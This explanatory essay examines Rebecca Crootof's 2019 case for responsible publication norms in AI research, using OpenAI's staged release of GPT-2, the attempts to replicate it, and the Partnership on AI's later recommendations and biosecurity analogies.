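# Rebecca Crootof's case for responsible publication norms in AI research

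## GPT-2's staged release and the custom of open publication in AI

A publication norm is a shared expectation in a research field about what to publish, when, and to whom. The main norm in artificial intelligence (AI) has long been openness, with researchers putting their papers, code and often finished systems online for anyone to use. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, argued that the field also needs agreed ways of deciding when work is risky enough to hold back. Her article came out on 24 October in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security. At the time, the AI laboratory OpenAI was about to finish releasing GPT-2, a text-generating system that it had made public in stages over most of a year because it feared misuse.

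Rebecca Crootof teaches at the University of Richmond School of Law and works on technology law, international law and torts. She also co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) with 25 others, including OpenAI staff. The report grew out of a workshop at Oxford.

Brundage and colleagues described AI as a dual-use technology, meaning that it has legitimate purposes but can also help people cause harm. For example, a program that finds security flaws in software is useful both to those who repair the flaws and to those who exploit them. The report's tentative proposals on openness included assessing risks before publication in areas of special concern and sharing some work only within a limited circle. It left open whether researchers should ever withhold or delay findings for security reasons, a question OpenAI had to answer a year later for its own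 system, GPT-2.

### Language models, weights and the habit of sharing

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that predicts text. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of writing from 8 million web pages, which it found by following links that Reddit users had rated well. The model is a neural network, a large web of simple units whose connections each have a numerical strength, called a parameter or weight. Training adjusts these numbers automatically, according to whether the model's predictions are right or wrong. The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. A user types an opening, and the software continues it by repeatedly adding a likely next word.

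The results were striking for the time. Given two sentences about scientists who discover English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 wrote a news story featuring a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. It also made mistakes, such as giving the unicorns four horns and sometimes describing fires burning under water. OpenAI estimated that the model wrote something reasonable about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, and did poorly on technical or obscure ones.

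Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model and modify it, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on chosen texts). A research paper provides only the method, and a reader who also has the code must still pay to train the model.

Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, traces the custom of releasing model weights to ordinary scientific practice. A typical paper reports an experiment on a model, and the code, like a biologist's lab notebook, lets others repeat it. When repeating the experiment would take weeks and thousands of dollars, colleagues expect researchers to upload the trained model too, so that others can check that it performs as described. Careers depend on conference papers, and reviewers look favourably on papers that link to code. Google and Facebook nevertheless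 kept some of their datasets private. The custom made no one responsible for asking whether a model might do harm once it was online, and Shevlane knew of no attempt before 2019 to reorganise the sharing of AI research around risk.

### The release, from February to November 2019

OpenAI has published two sets of parameter counts for the three smaller versions of GPT-2. Until May 2019 it listed them as 117, 345 and 762 million; from August it listed the same models as 124, 355 and 774 million. The text below uses the later figures.

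On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. It published a technical paper and the 124-million-parameter model, with code for generating text from it. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions. The announcement listed the uses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Shevlane and Dafoe point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that "responsible disclosure" comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker first and the public later. OpenAI admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other groups could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit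 how many did so at first and give the field time to talk.

OpenAI thanked Crootof, among others, for comments on drafts of the announcement, and she thanked two OpenAI employees, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, for conversations that informed her article. She was therefore well placed to describe the episode, but not entirely detached from it.

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 only partly because it feared misuse. Its staff had been trying out the model during 2018, and a senior employee, whom Shevlane calls by the pseudonym Cameron, recalled people urging the company not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Cameron also called the withholding "a symbolic thing", because the field would need new habits once models became more dangerous and OpenAI wanted to start early. In January 2019, Google researchers published a blog post about a related system and listed writing realistic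 long articles among its exciting applications. OpenAI's staff concluded that others would soon be discussing the same capability, and they wanted to frame the subject first. Since OpenAI meant the decision partly as practice for later models, it could have been sensible even if GPT-2 was harmless.

The day after the decision, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly with hostility, and that many suspected a bid for publicity. Howard was undecided, but estimated that copying the model would take about $100,000 and at least a couple of months.

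In its February announcement, OpenAI committed only to discussing its strategy again in six months and did not promise to ever release the full model. In May it settled on what it called staged release, which meant publishing a family of models gradually, from weaker to stronger, and studying the effects between steps. It released the 355-million-parameter version, partly because it judged that many others could already train something similar, and gave selected partners in AI and security research access to the two larger ones. To help people working on detection, it also published output from every size of the model, roughly 250,000 samples for each combination of model and generation settings.

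No rule sets how long the pauses in a staged release should last. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which uses GPT-2 as its example of the method, estimates that substantial research on social effects takes anywhere from several weeks to years. The method also fails if the stronger versions leak early. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as a hosted service, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

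The 774-million-parameter model followed in August, along with a technical report and a template for legal agreements between organisations that want to share models privately. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had yet published a full-size model. Four universities and institutes were studying the models on OpenAI's behalf. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had generated many GPT-2 samples and selected the ones the readers saw.

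In November OpenAI released the full model, including its weights. Other developers had published larger language models since August, so withholding this one longer would have offered little protection. OpenAI still kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

Cornell researchers had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI treated the small last increase, 0.19 points, as a reason to release the full model. The larger increase, 0.65 points, had come with the model it made public in August.

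To detect GPT-2's output, OpenAI fine-tuned a language model as a classifier, which caught about 95% of the full model's text. The company had estimated in August that a detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate in real use, and in November it conceded that 95% was too low for the classifier to work alone. It published the classifier for other researchers to study, knowing that this would also help people who wanted to evade it.

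In the third test, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on material from four extremist ideologies and showed that the resulting models could generate propaganda for each. The test did not show whether any extremist group had tried this or whether the propaganda would persuade anyone.

Finally, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had come across talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no working code, instructions or actual cases. This is limited evidence about the full model, because until then OpenAI had released only the weaker versions, and the company acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The absence of misuse also cannot show whether the caution had worked or had been unnecessary.

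### Who followed OpenAI and who did not

Several developers held back models of their own in the months after February. Hugging Face, a language software company, published a conversational system based on GPT-2 but withheld its largest version. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter variant of its text generator, citing the model sizes others had already made public.

The most elaborate case was Grover, which researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built both to write fake news and to recognise it. Rowan Zellers, who led the work, explained the release in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019). Partly inspired by OpenAI's example, the team put the smaller models online for everyone but shared the largest model's weights only with research teams that applied and were vetted, more than 30 in all. Zellers was not satisfied with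 this process because the checks took a lot of time, the team had invented the rules alone, and the next group with a stronger generator might choose quite different ones. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the team released the largest model's weights to everybody several months later.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, came close to ending OpenAI's experiment early. In the spring of 2019, Leahy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using free computing time from a Google research programme. The work took about 200 hours and cost Leahy €600 to €800. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), Leahy announced a plan to release the model publicly on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to. After discussions with OpenAI and others, Leahy kept it private, a decision Crootof presents as a deliberate contribution to responsible release norms.

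Crootof also writes that Leahy "independently replicated" the unreleased GPT-2, which overstates the result. After OpenAI helped evaluate the copy, Leahy reported that it performed significantly worse than the original. On three standard tests of perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, OpenAI's model scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, while Leahy's scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. Leahy doubted that the copy was as dangerous a text generator as even the smallest GPT-2. However, its faults looked easy to fix, and a better-equipped group might have used it as a shortcut, so withholding it still served a purpose.

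Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did publish a copy of GPT-2. Between OpenAI's August and November releases, they and their colleagues announced the 1.5-billion-parameter model in *OpenGPT-2* and put its weights online. Neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted Grover's public code and rebuilt the training data from Reddit links, since OpenAI had not released its own. Their model's perplexity was similar to the original's on most datasets. The training used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google again supplied. They intended the release to show that copying GPT-2 was easy and that holding it back was therefore futile.

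The copy cost half as much as Howard had forecast but took longer to arrive. Nobody published a model of GPT-2's full size for about six months after the first announcement. It is hard to say how much of that delay OpenAI's decision caused, because the groups that had replicated the model privately may have had commercial reasons to keep quiet.

People were still downloading the students' dataset close to 500,000 times a month after the dispute, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). The cost of copying GPT-2 also kept falling. Willison's *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (May 2024) described a way to retrain the smallest GPT-2 from scratch for $20.

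Crootof includes Hugging Face, Grover's creators, AI21 Labs and Leahy among the developers whom OpenAI had influenced. She omits the Brown students, whose model was already online when she wrote, so her evidence that a new norm was forming comes only from developers who had withheld something.

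## Crootof's argument for shared publication norms

Crootof takes no side on whether GPT-2 was dangerous enough to withhold. What matters to her is that OpenAI's decision got people discussing when to restrict access to AI research, and she wants the field to agree on principles before harder cases arrive. Evidence that GPT-2 was harmless would therefore not refute her. Crootof does not number the steps of her reasoning, but it comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

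1. AI research can lead to harm through accidents, through deliberate misuse, and through changes to social, political and economic structures.
2. The ethical guidelines written for AI rarely tell researchers what they owe to others when they publish.
3. Researchers can publish later what they hold back now, but they cannot take back what they have published, and nobody can fully foresee how others will use it.
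4. A strict rule of precaution would nevertheless paralyse useful work.
5. Market and political incentives favour immediate, concrete benefits over distant or diffuse risks, and so distort decisions that people make case by case.

Therefore the field needs shared principles, agreed in advance, for weighing the risks of publication, and eventually institutions to apply and develop them.

### Why principles, and why in advance

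Crootof's examples of accidents and misuse are familiar. Software that reads medical images can misdiagnose patients from groups that were scarce in its training data, and people can use faked video for blackmail or to sway an election. To illustrate structural risk, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, point to the European railways before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, this helped cause the war, although the trains worked as their builders intended. AI might unsettle nuclear deterrence in a similar way if it helped one state track another's missiles and submarines. The second state, afraid of losing its means of retaliation, would be under pressure to escalate first in a crisis.

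Such risks are hard to account for in a decision about a single paper. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many of these situations, the danger would stay about the same even if one actor behaved differently. That is a good reason for a field-wide norm, but it also means one laboratory may achieve little by withholding one result.

Crootof sees a gap in existing guidelines and names only three documents that discussed limiting publication: the report on malicious use by Brundage and colleagues, which she co-wrote; OpenAI's charter, in which the company predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less; and an assessment list connected with the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). She does not report how many guidelines she checked, so her claim of a gap rests on her knowledge of the field. She also quotes Stephen Merity, a machine learning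 researcher, who said during the GPT-2 dispute that "none of us have any consensus" on responsible disclosure.

Crootof calls the irreversibility of publication the Pandora's Box problem. Three months before her article, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, had described a similar "access ratchet," in which it is generally impossible to take away access to a technology once people have it. They also explained that several steps lie between publication and harm. Malicious users must first learn that a capability exists and believe that it would help them. They then need the skills and money to turn it into a working tool, and they will stop using the tool if it does not benefit them. Face2Face, whose developers had kept their code private, is a technique for changing a person's expressions in a video in real time. It had existed for three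 years without anyone building an easy-to-use product from it.

The irreversibility argument is stronger for some kinds of publication than for others. A paper and a ready-to-run program are equally hard to recall, but the program saves a malicious user most of the work. Waiting is also less reversible than Crootof's wording suggests. A laboratory can release a model a year late, but people cannot recover the benefits they missed during that year.

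Crootof does not think researchers should withhold almost everything, even if they cannot undo publication or predict its effects. The precautionary principle says that people should avoid an action that might cause serious harm, even without proof that it will. A strong version of it would delay socially useful technologies along with dangerous ones. Since Crootof also rejects publishing everything, somebody has to weigh each case.

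The premise about incentives is meant to rule out leaving that weighing to each laboratory. Crootof gives no example to support this premise, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe give a good one. In early 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed someone. Its sensors had detected the person early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. People who settle their principles before such pressures arise have less reason to bend them. Crootof claims only that this approach would make decisions more likely to rest on considered reasoning and less likely to rest on self-interest, which may be unconscious.

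That explains why principles should come first better than it explains why everyone should share them. Ovadya and Whittlestone's "defector problem" gives part of the reason for sharing them. If some researchers agree to hold work back, others can ignore the agreement and gain a competitive edge, so a norm that only careful researchers follow puts them at a disadvantage. Solving this takes more than a common list of questions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think a collective norm requires a common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, the technical means to monitor compliance and the political means to punish violators. Crootof accepts that compliance will always be limited, but thinks it would still be valuable to get researchers into the habit of imagining how their work could go wrong. Her premises support that habit well, but give much weaker support to the hope that a whole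 field could keep something dangerous out of circulation.

### The ten factors, applied to GPT-2

Crootof thought OpenAI had focused on deliberate misuse and on bias, such as GPT-2's tendency to associate men with the word "criminal". She proposed ten factors that a fuller norm might include. The table compares them with OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019.

| Factor | What researchers should ask | What OpenAI covered in February 2019 |
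|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | Could harm come from accidents, misuse, structural change or other side effects? | Misuse in detail and bias in a phrase. One structural effect: cheap fake content would force the public to trust online text less. Nothing on harm from accidents. |
| Harmed subject | Who or what would suffer: individuals, vulnerable groups, societies, other living things, the environment, institutions? | The public, and the targets of impersonation and abuse. Nothing on which groups were most exposed. |
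| Type | Would the harm affect health, human rights, economic stability or the environment? Would it fall on particular victims or spread widely? | Deception, abuse and spam, with no analysis of the harm they would do. |
| Magnitude | How great could the damage be, and can anyone measure it? | Misuse "at scale", with no estimate. |
| Likelihood | How probable is the harm, and what resources would an attacker need? | Malicious actors already used automated tools and fake accounts. No estimate of probability or of an attacker's costs. |
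| Time frame | When might the harm occur, and is there time to prepare? | Withholding would give the field time for discussion. No forecast of when misuse might begin. |
| Permanence | Would the harm pass or last? | Nothing. |
| Response | Can anyone limit, reverse or insure against the harm? | A call for countermeasures and government monitoring, and a suggestion of legal penalties. No working defence. |
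| Information and power asymmetries | Would victims learn of the harm, trace it to its source and obtain redress? | Nothing. |
| Opportunity costs | What benefits would people lose if the work stayed private? | Possible uses in writing, dialogue, translation and speech recognition. No estimate of what withholding would cost. |

The gap on information and power is the most serious, because victims would struggle to notice GPT-2's likely harms. Someone who reads a fake article may never learn that it is fake. A person who loses money to a phishing message will notice the loss, but probably won't know that a language model wrote the message, let alone which model or who released it. If OpenAI had taken this question seriously in February, it would have had reason to work on tools for recognising machine-written text, which it helped researchers develop from May onwards.

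OpenAI also considered whether others would soon publish the same thing anyway, and used this to help justify each of its later releases. Google had a similar test. In a 2019 statement quoted by Ovadya and Whittlestone, Google listed the "nature and uniqueness" of research among the things it reviewed before sharing it. Crootof's list omits this question, which is a real weakness. Crootof does ask what resources an attacker would need, but an attacker needs very few if another laboratory has already put an equivalent model online.

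The list also has no weights, no threshold for withholding work, and no rule for when the factors conflict, so two careful researchers could give the same answers to all ten questions and still disagree about whether to publish. The factors conflicted in the case of GPT-2. Keeping the full model private made misuse less likely, but it also kept the model from independent researchers who might have worked on defences and from people with harmless uses for it.

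Crootof concedes that there will rarely be a clear-cut answer, and she presents the factors only as possibilities. She mentions a method from computer security called DREAD, which scores a threat on potential damage, reliability of the attack, ease of exploitation, number of users affected and ease of discovery. Scores allow cases to be compared, but someone still has to decide what score is too high. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019), published the same month as Crootof's article, offers no rule either. It recommends that conferences and laboratories experiment with different publication processes and share the results, and it leaves the deeper conflicts between openness and caution to future ethical and philosophical work.

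Because Crootof wants principles that restrain self-interest, the lack of weights matters more for her argument than it would for a simple checklist. A company eager to publish can consider all ten factors and give most of the weight to opportunity costs, while one that prefers secrecy can focus on magnitude. The list makes risks harder to overlook, but it does much less to stop people from reaching the conclusion they wanted.

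Crootof also does not connect the answers to particular ways of releasing a system. Ovadya and Whittlestone divide this choice into what to release, when, and to whom. Researchers can publish anything from a paper to a trained model or a program that anyone can run. They can do so at once, on a fixed date, in stages, or after an outside event such as someone else's replication. They can give access to everybody, to individually approved applicants, or to organisations that have passed an audit. Brundage and colleagues had already raised the possibility of letting customers use a system through a central provider without ever receiving its technical details. A complete norm would match levels of risk to these options. Ovadya and Whittlestone call such a guide a "release rubric", but they did not write one.

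### Who decides, and what would make researchers comply

Crootof leaves open who should do the weighing. Her candidates are the research team, its institution, an independent board inside or outside the institution, a private or government body, and a domestic or international organisation. She suggests that several may be needed, since each would judge some harms better than others.

Crootof's premise about incentives counts against leaving the decision to the researchers alone. They know their system best, but they also have the most to gain from publishing it or, in a company, perhaps from keeping it secret. Ovadya and Whittlestone add that machine learning researchers may lack the expertise to judge hazards such as disinformation, and propose funding outside specialists to do it. They also think an external body that managed standard release procedures could reduce misuse without concentrating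 power in a few laboratories. Such a body would need access to unpublished work and the authority to delay its release, and Crootof does not discuss how it would get either.

Crootof suggests nuclear research, the life sciences and cryptography as models, since these fields have long been developing norms for releasing dangerous work. She does not describe those norms or ask how well they would suit AI. Ovadya and Whittlestone develop the comparison further, and they warn that a norm in another field may not be widely followed there or do more good than harm. Several of the practices they describe also address problems other than publication. Biosafety rules govern how laboratories handle infectious organisms, and ethics boards protect people who take part in studies. Coordinated disclosure in computer security is closer to what Crootof wants, because it governs when a finding becomes public.

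Crootof's proposals for getting researchers to comply range from voluntary practices to formal requirements. Researchers could voluntarily complete a checklist, such as the European one then being tested, or an algorithmic impact assessment, which is a structured study of the harms a system might cause. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst had proposed such assessments for companies that sell crime-prediction software. Conferences and journals could make considering harms part of peer review.

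The stronger measures are legal and financial. Legislators could make states, companies or individuals liable for harm that their technology enables, which would give developers a financial reason to look for risks before release. Liability would work poorly where victims cannot trace the harm to its source, as with much machine-written text. Governments could also use tax incentives to encourage research in particular areas, and public agencies and charities could require a thorough risk assessment before awarding a contract or grant. These requirements would affect many university researchers early in their work, but not companies that fund their own.

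Some of these ideas have since become practice. The European Commission published the final version of its checklist, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, in July 2020, after a trial involving more than 350 organisations and individuals. It helps developers assess their own systems and is not used to decide whether they may publish.

Peer review now has firmer rules. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine learning conference, requires authors to complete a checklist that covers research ethics and effects on society, though they need not write a separate section on broader impacts. Its code of ethics advises authors to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct. The organisers can reject a paper that violates the code, or revoke its publication later. The code also encourages authors to share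 their code and model weights so that outsiders can examine them, but it has no rule for which aim should prevail when they conflict, a problem that Crootof's list also left unsolved.

According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), papers accepted at that language processing conference and later ones in the same family include the authors' completed checklist, which covers the potential impacts of the work. Readers can therefore see what the authors considered. But conference rules don't apply to a company that puts a model online without submitting a paper.

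The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, is a formal requirement of the kind Crootof had in mind, but its rules for high-risk systems apply to products, not research papers. Providers of such systems, which include tools for hiring staff or detecting exam fraud, will have to set up risk management before putting them on the market. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

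The Act also offers one answer to Crootof's worry that precaution can be paralysing. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act combines precaution with proportionality, so providers must guard against misuse they could reasonably foresee, not every conceivable harm. The paper proposes adjusting the requirements to the severity and uncertainty of the risks, which is a step towards the weighting that Crootof's factors lack.

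### Crootof's work at DARPA

In 2024 Crootof was the first visiting scholar for ethical, legal and societal implications at DARPA, the US defence research agency. Her *Front- and Back-End Accountability for Military AI* describes questions for the agency's programme managers, such as who would bear a technology's risks and how people might misuse it. One is whether the risks are only marginal compared with what existing technology already allows, a consideration absent from her 2019 list. *Rebecca Crootof on AI, DARPA, and the ELSI Framework* (Frazier, Crootof and Patja, 2024) discusses how she was building an assessment into the planning of every new programme, with outside experts where possible. She wanted staff to keep returning to the questions as the work went on, and said that treating the assessment as a box to tick would be a failure. The work concerned what DARPA should build and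 how, not what researchers should publish, and Crootof does not connect it to her Lawfare article in either source.

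## The Partnership on AI's recommendations and the attempts to apply them

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include technology companies, universities and civil-society groups, started work on publication norms seven months before Crootof's article appeared. Its founding principles include a commitment to open research, so the question of when to restrict research was awkward for it. Crootof cited its first event on publication norms as evidence of OpenAI's influence, and the Partnership later put her article on its project's reading list.

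### From a dinner to a white paper

In early March 2019, a few weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-2, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI hosted a dinner where groups of guests from the AI field played the review panel of an imaginary company. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, 2019) describes the exercise. Each group had to decide whether to publish an invented breakthrough, such as a system that generates video or one that finds security flaws in software, along with its code, training data and trained model.

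The discussion suggested that a review panel could delay publication but probably not prevent it, since another laboratory might publish similar work within months or years. The value of a delay then depends on whether anyone uses the time to build defences. Several guests doubted that a company could keep a major advance secret, because leaks sometimes force companies to publish before they are ready. Many thought it easier to prevent harm while designing a project than after finishing it, and this idea became one of the white paper's recommendations.

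After the dinner, 20 AI researchers answered a short survey, which Leibowicz and colleagues call unscientific. One group wanted openness in almost all cases, another favoured review before publication, and a third preferred sharing within trusted circles. But they agreed that if the field restricted publication, everyone should follow the same rules. This matches Crootof's case for shared principles, but a survey of 20 people who took part in an event on the subject is weak evidence of what the field thought.

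By August 2019, OpenAI was also working with the Partnership on a list of questions for scientists to consider before publishing. Two public workshops followed, on 13 and 20 May 2020, with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, another non-profit. The institute made six proposals in its *Report on Publications Norms for Responsible AI* (2020). Two of them, impact statements and a peer review that considers risks, reappeared in the white paper. The white paper left out others, including extra pages for negative results and a public forecast of a project's results and social effects before it begins. It also left out the institute's idea of a record of papers rejected as too risky, with details of their authors, to help check that reviewers did not discriminate. The record would have been useful, since without it outsiders cannot tell how often a norm stops a paper. The institute also considered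 whether strict norms might create a "black market" for AI research.

The Partnership on AI published *Managing the Risks of AI Research* on 6 May 2021. Rosie Campbell led the writing. Aviv Ovadya, whose work on release practices is similar in places to Crootof's list, was a main contributor. Miles Brundage and Toby Shevlane gave feedback, as did employees of Facebook, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, companies whose research the norms would affect. The white paper does not, however, represent the views of any one member of the Partnership.

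Two years of consultation had not produced agreement. Some researchers thought the effects of their work on society were not their concern. Others felt responsible but did not know what to do about it, as Abuhamad and Rheault had also found in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact for the Very First Time* (2020). The Partnership decided research was moving too fast to wait for consensus.

### The six recommendations

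The white paper concerns downstream consequences, the Partnership's term for the eventual effects of research on society, usually through its application. It covers preprints, blog posts and code as well as journal and conference papers.

The first two recommendations are for individual researchers. They should report in every paper, even when nobody requires it, what the work contributes and why they did it, what its downstream consequences might be, and how much computing power it used. Others can use the computing figure to estimate what an attacker would need to train a similar model. Researchers should also make downstream consequences a normal topic of discussion, for example by holding seminars on them or asking colleagues what uses they foresee.

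The next two recommendations are that research leaders in universities and companies should start reviewing consequences while a project is still an idea, and should praise researchers who identify possible harms. Researchers otherwise have good reasons to keep quiet, because they may lose funding, have a paper rejected, or see a competitor publish first while their own work is stuck in review. The Partnership argues that if leaders deal with risks early, conferences and journals should rarely need to withhold a paper.

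American universities already have institutional review boards, which approve studies involving human participants. The Partnership doubts that these boards could take on the job. Much AI research is privately funded and lies outside their authority, and they generally consider risks to participants, not to the rest of society.

The last two recommendations are for conferences and journals. Peer reviewers should assess how well authors have engaged with downstream consequences, and a separate process should decide what to do about papers that pose serious risks.

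### Judging risk without punishing honesty

Crootof's ten factors do not indicate how much any one paper should discuss. The Partnership recommends that authors concentrate on the capability their own paper adds and match the length of the discussion to the size of the contribution. Otherwise every paper on facial recognition would repeat the same warning about surveillance. A small improvement may need only a sentence citing an earlier, fuller discussion, while a breakthrough needs its own discussion.

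This saves work, but the size of a contribution is a poor guide to its danger. The Partnership concedes that a small improvement to a technology with well-known harms could push it past a tipping point into wide use, and it leaves such cases to the separate risk review. It also admits that researchers might play down their contribution to avoid the longer discussion. OpenAI, for example, could easily have presented GPT-2 as a larger version of an existing model or, going by its output, as a major advance.

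The Partnership also recommends that ordinary peer reviewers decide only whether the authors have thought seriously about consequences, much as they already judge whether authors know the earlier literature. A panel of experts from several disciplines decides whether the work is too dangerous to publish. The panel looks first for a way to publish it in some form, for example by redacting details that would help an attacker, releasing the work in stages, or giving the code only to vetted people. The paper can still be delayed or withheld.

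The division makes sense, because someone who can check a proof may know little about election fraud. But the white paper sets no standard for the panel to apply, and it leaves editorial policy to each conference or journal. Review at submission may also come too late, because redacting the conference version achieves little if the paper and code are already online.

Finally, the Partnership wants to protect candid authors. If a conference rejected papers because of the risks their authors described, authors would soon stop describing them. In its white paper, the Partnership therefore warns against judging a paper solely by the dangers its authors list, and tells reviewers to credit a thorough discussion. This protection is incomplete because the expert panel may still use what the authors disclose. An author who reveals a danger the panel would have missed could be worse off than one who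 stays silent.

### More disclosure, less withholding

Most of the recommendations ask researchers to publish more than they did before. The Partnership regards wide publication as the responsible choice for most research because it spreads the benefits and lets others find and study the harms. It reserves redaction and staged release for rare cases. Crootof instead starts from a decision to withhold a model and asks how researchers should make such decisions, though she too values openness and wants them to explain their reasons.

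A researcher can follow all the Partnership's advice on disclosure by describing a dangerous model's risks well, and still put the model online. But researchers give up much less by disclosing risks than by withholding their work, so more of them are likely to agree to disclosure.

The Partnership tried to reduce the professional disadvantages of withholding research. Researchers who delay a paper risk losing credit for a discovery. On its project page, the Partnership suggests that they publish a cryptographic hash of the text, a short code computed from the paper that reveals nothing useful about its contents but lets them prove later that they had already written it. Conferences could also accept a paper and postpone its publication, and researchers could show employers a log of such papers. These measures would need conferences to cooperate. For example, a conference that requires all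 data to be public could reject a paper because the team withheld its training data for safety reasons.

### What AI could borrow from biology

The Partnership found it hard to apply computer security's practice of coordinated disclosure to AI. Coordinated disclosure gives a software maker early warning of a flaw it can repair, but nobody can fix people's tendency to believe a realistic fake video. Biology seemed a closer match, and the white paper suggests two possible models from it, an advisory board and a scale of risk levels.

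The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on dual-use biological research. The government created it after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax attacks of the same year. The Partnership encouraged the AI field to consider creating a similar body without waiting for a disaster.

NSABB's handling of research on H5N1 bird flu shows the limits of the model. Scientists had altered the virus so that it could spread between mammals, and the board recommended redacting parts of the work before publication. Richards reports in *A Call to Stop H5N1 Research* that 39 influenza researchers then announced, in January 2012, a voluntary two-month pause in such experiments to allow an international discussion. NSABB reversed its recommendation after receiving a revised manuscript, so, as the Partnership on AI points out, nobody learned whether the original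 advice would have been followed. The pause shows that scientists can agree to stop for a while, though a few dozen specialists can do this more easily than the thousands of people who train AI models.

Advisory boards are also vulnerable to the governments that appoint them. Begley and Morgan (2014) reported for Reuters in July that officials had dismissed 11 of NSABB's 23 members by email on a Sunday night, during the worst American biosafety crisis in years. Two of the 11 said they had received no warning.

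American oversight of risky biology was still changing in 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, a 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

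The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a biological agent more harmful in certain ways and could seriously damage society. A single independent body must review any project that might fall into this category before an agency can fund it. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for the life sciences for up to five years.

The policy also covers publication, though in less detail. Research institutions must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security or the safety and security of research. Safeguards in a project's risk plan can include alerting journal publishers before submitting a manuscript. The policy only suggests that journals review risky manuscripts more strictly. It bans purely computational research only if a country or organisation of concern is involved, and it merely encourages institutions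 without federal funding to adopt similar oversight.

Agencies had until mid-October to set up the review body and until mid-November to issue guidance. The US National Institutes of Health announced in *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects already flagged would stay paused until it had set its own requirements. Scientists' reactions were mixed, according to a summary by the Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the vague wording would make it harder to know what the government would fund, although biology has had far longer than AI to settle such definitions.

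Biosafety levels are a more modest model. They sort laboratory work by risk and prescribe precautions for each level. Under a draft policy that the NIH (2026) published in August, reporting requirements would also depend on the level. Laboratories at the two highest levels, 3 and 4, would have to report every incident, including a possible exposure. At level 2, they would have to report only incidents that met further conditions, such as a suspected infection.

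The Partnership suggested that AI research could have levels too, each with its own publication strategy. Its white paper lists six features that might put research at a higher level:

- It makes an activity possible on a vastly larger scale.
- It affects vulnerable communities or uses protected characteristics, such as race.
- It makes a significant advance in a contentious area.
- It departs radically from the usual designs for AI systems.
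- It helps machines impersonate people or human abilities.
- It has uses that could infringe human rights or civil liberties, or weaken institutions.

GPT-2 would have qualified on at least the first and fifth points, as would most language models since. A scale that puts nearly all of them near the top would not help a conference choose which to examine. The list is also only a start, since it does not define the levels or attach duties to them.

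### Impact statements at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, tried the disclosure approach before the white paper came out. In 2020 it required every paper to include a broader impact statement about the work's possible good and bad effects on society. The statement did not count towards the page limit.

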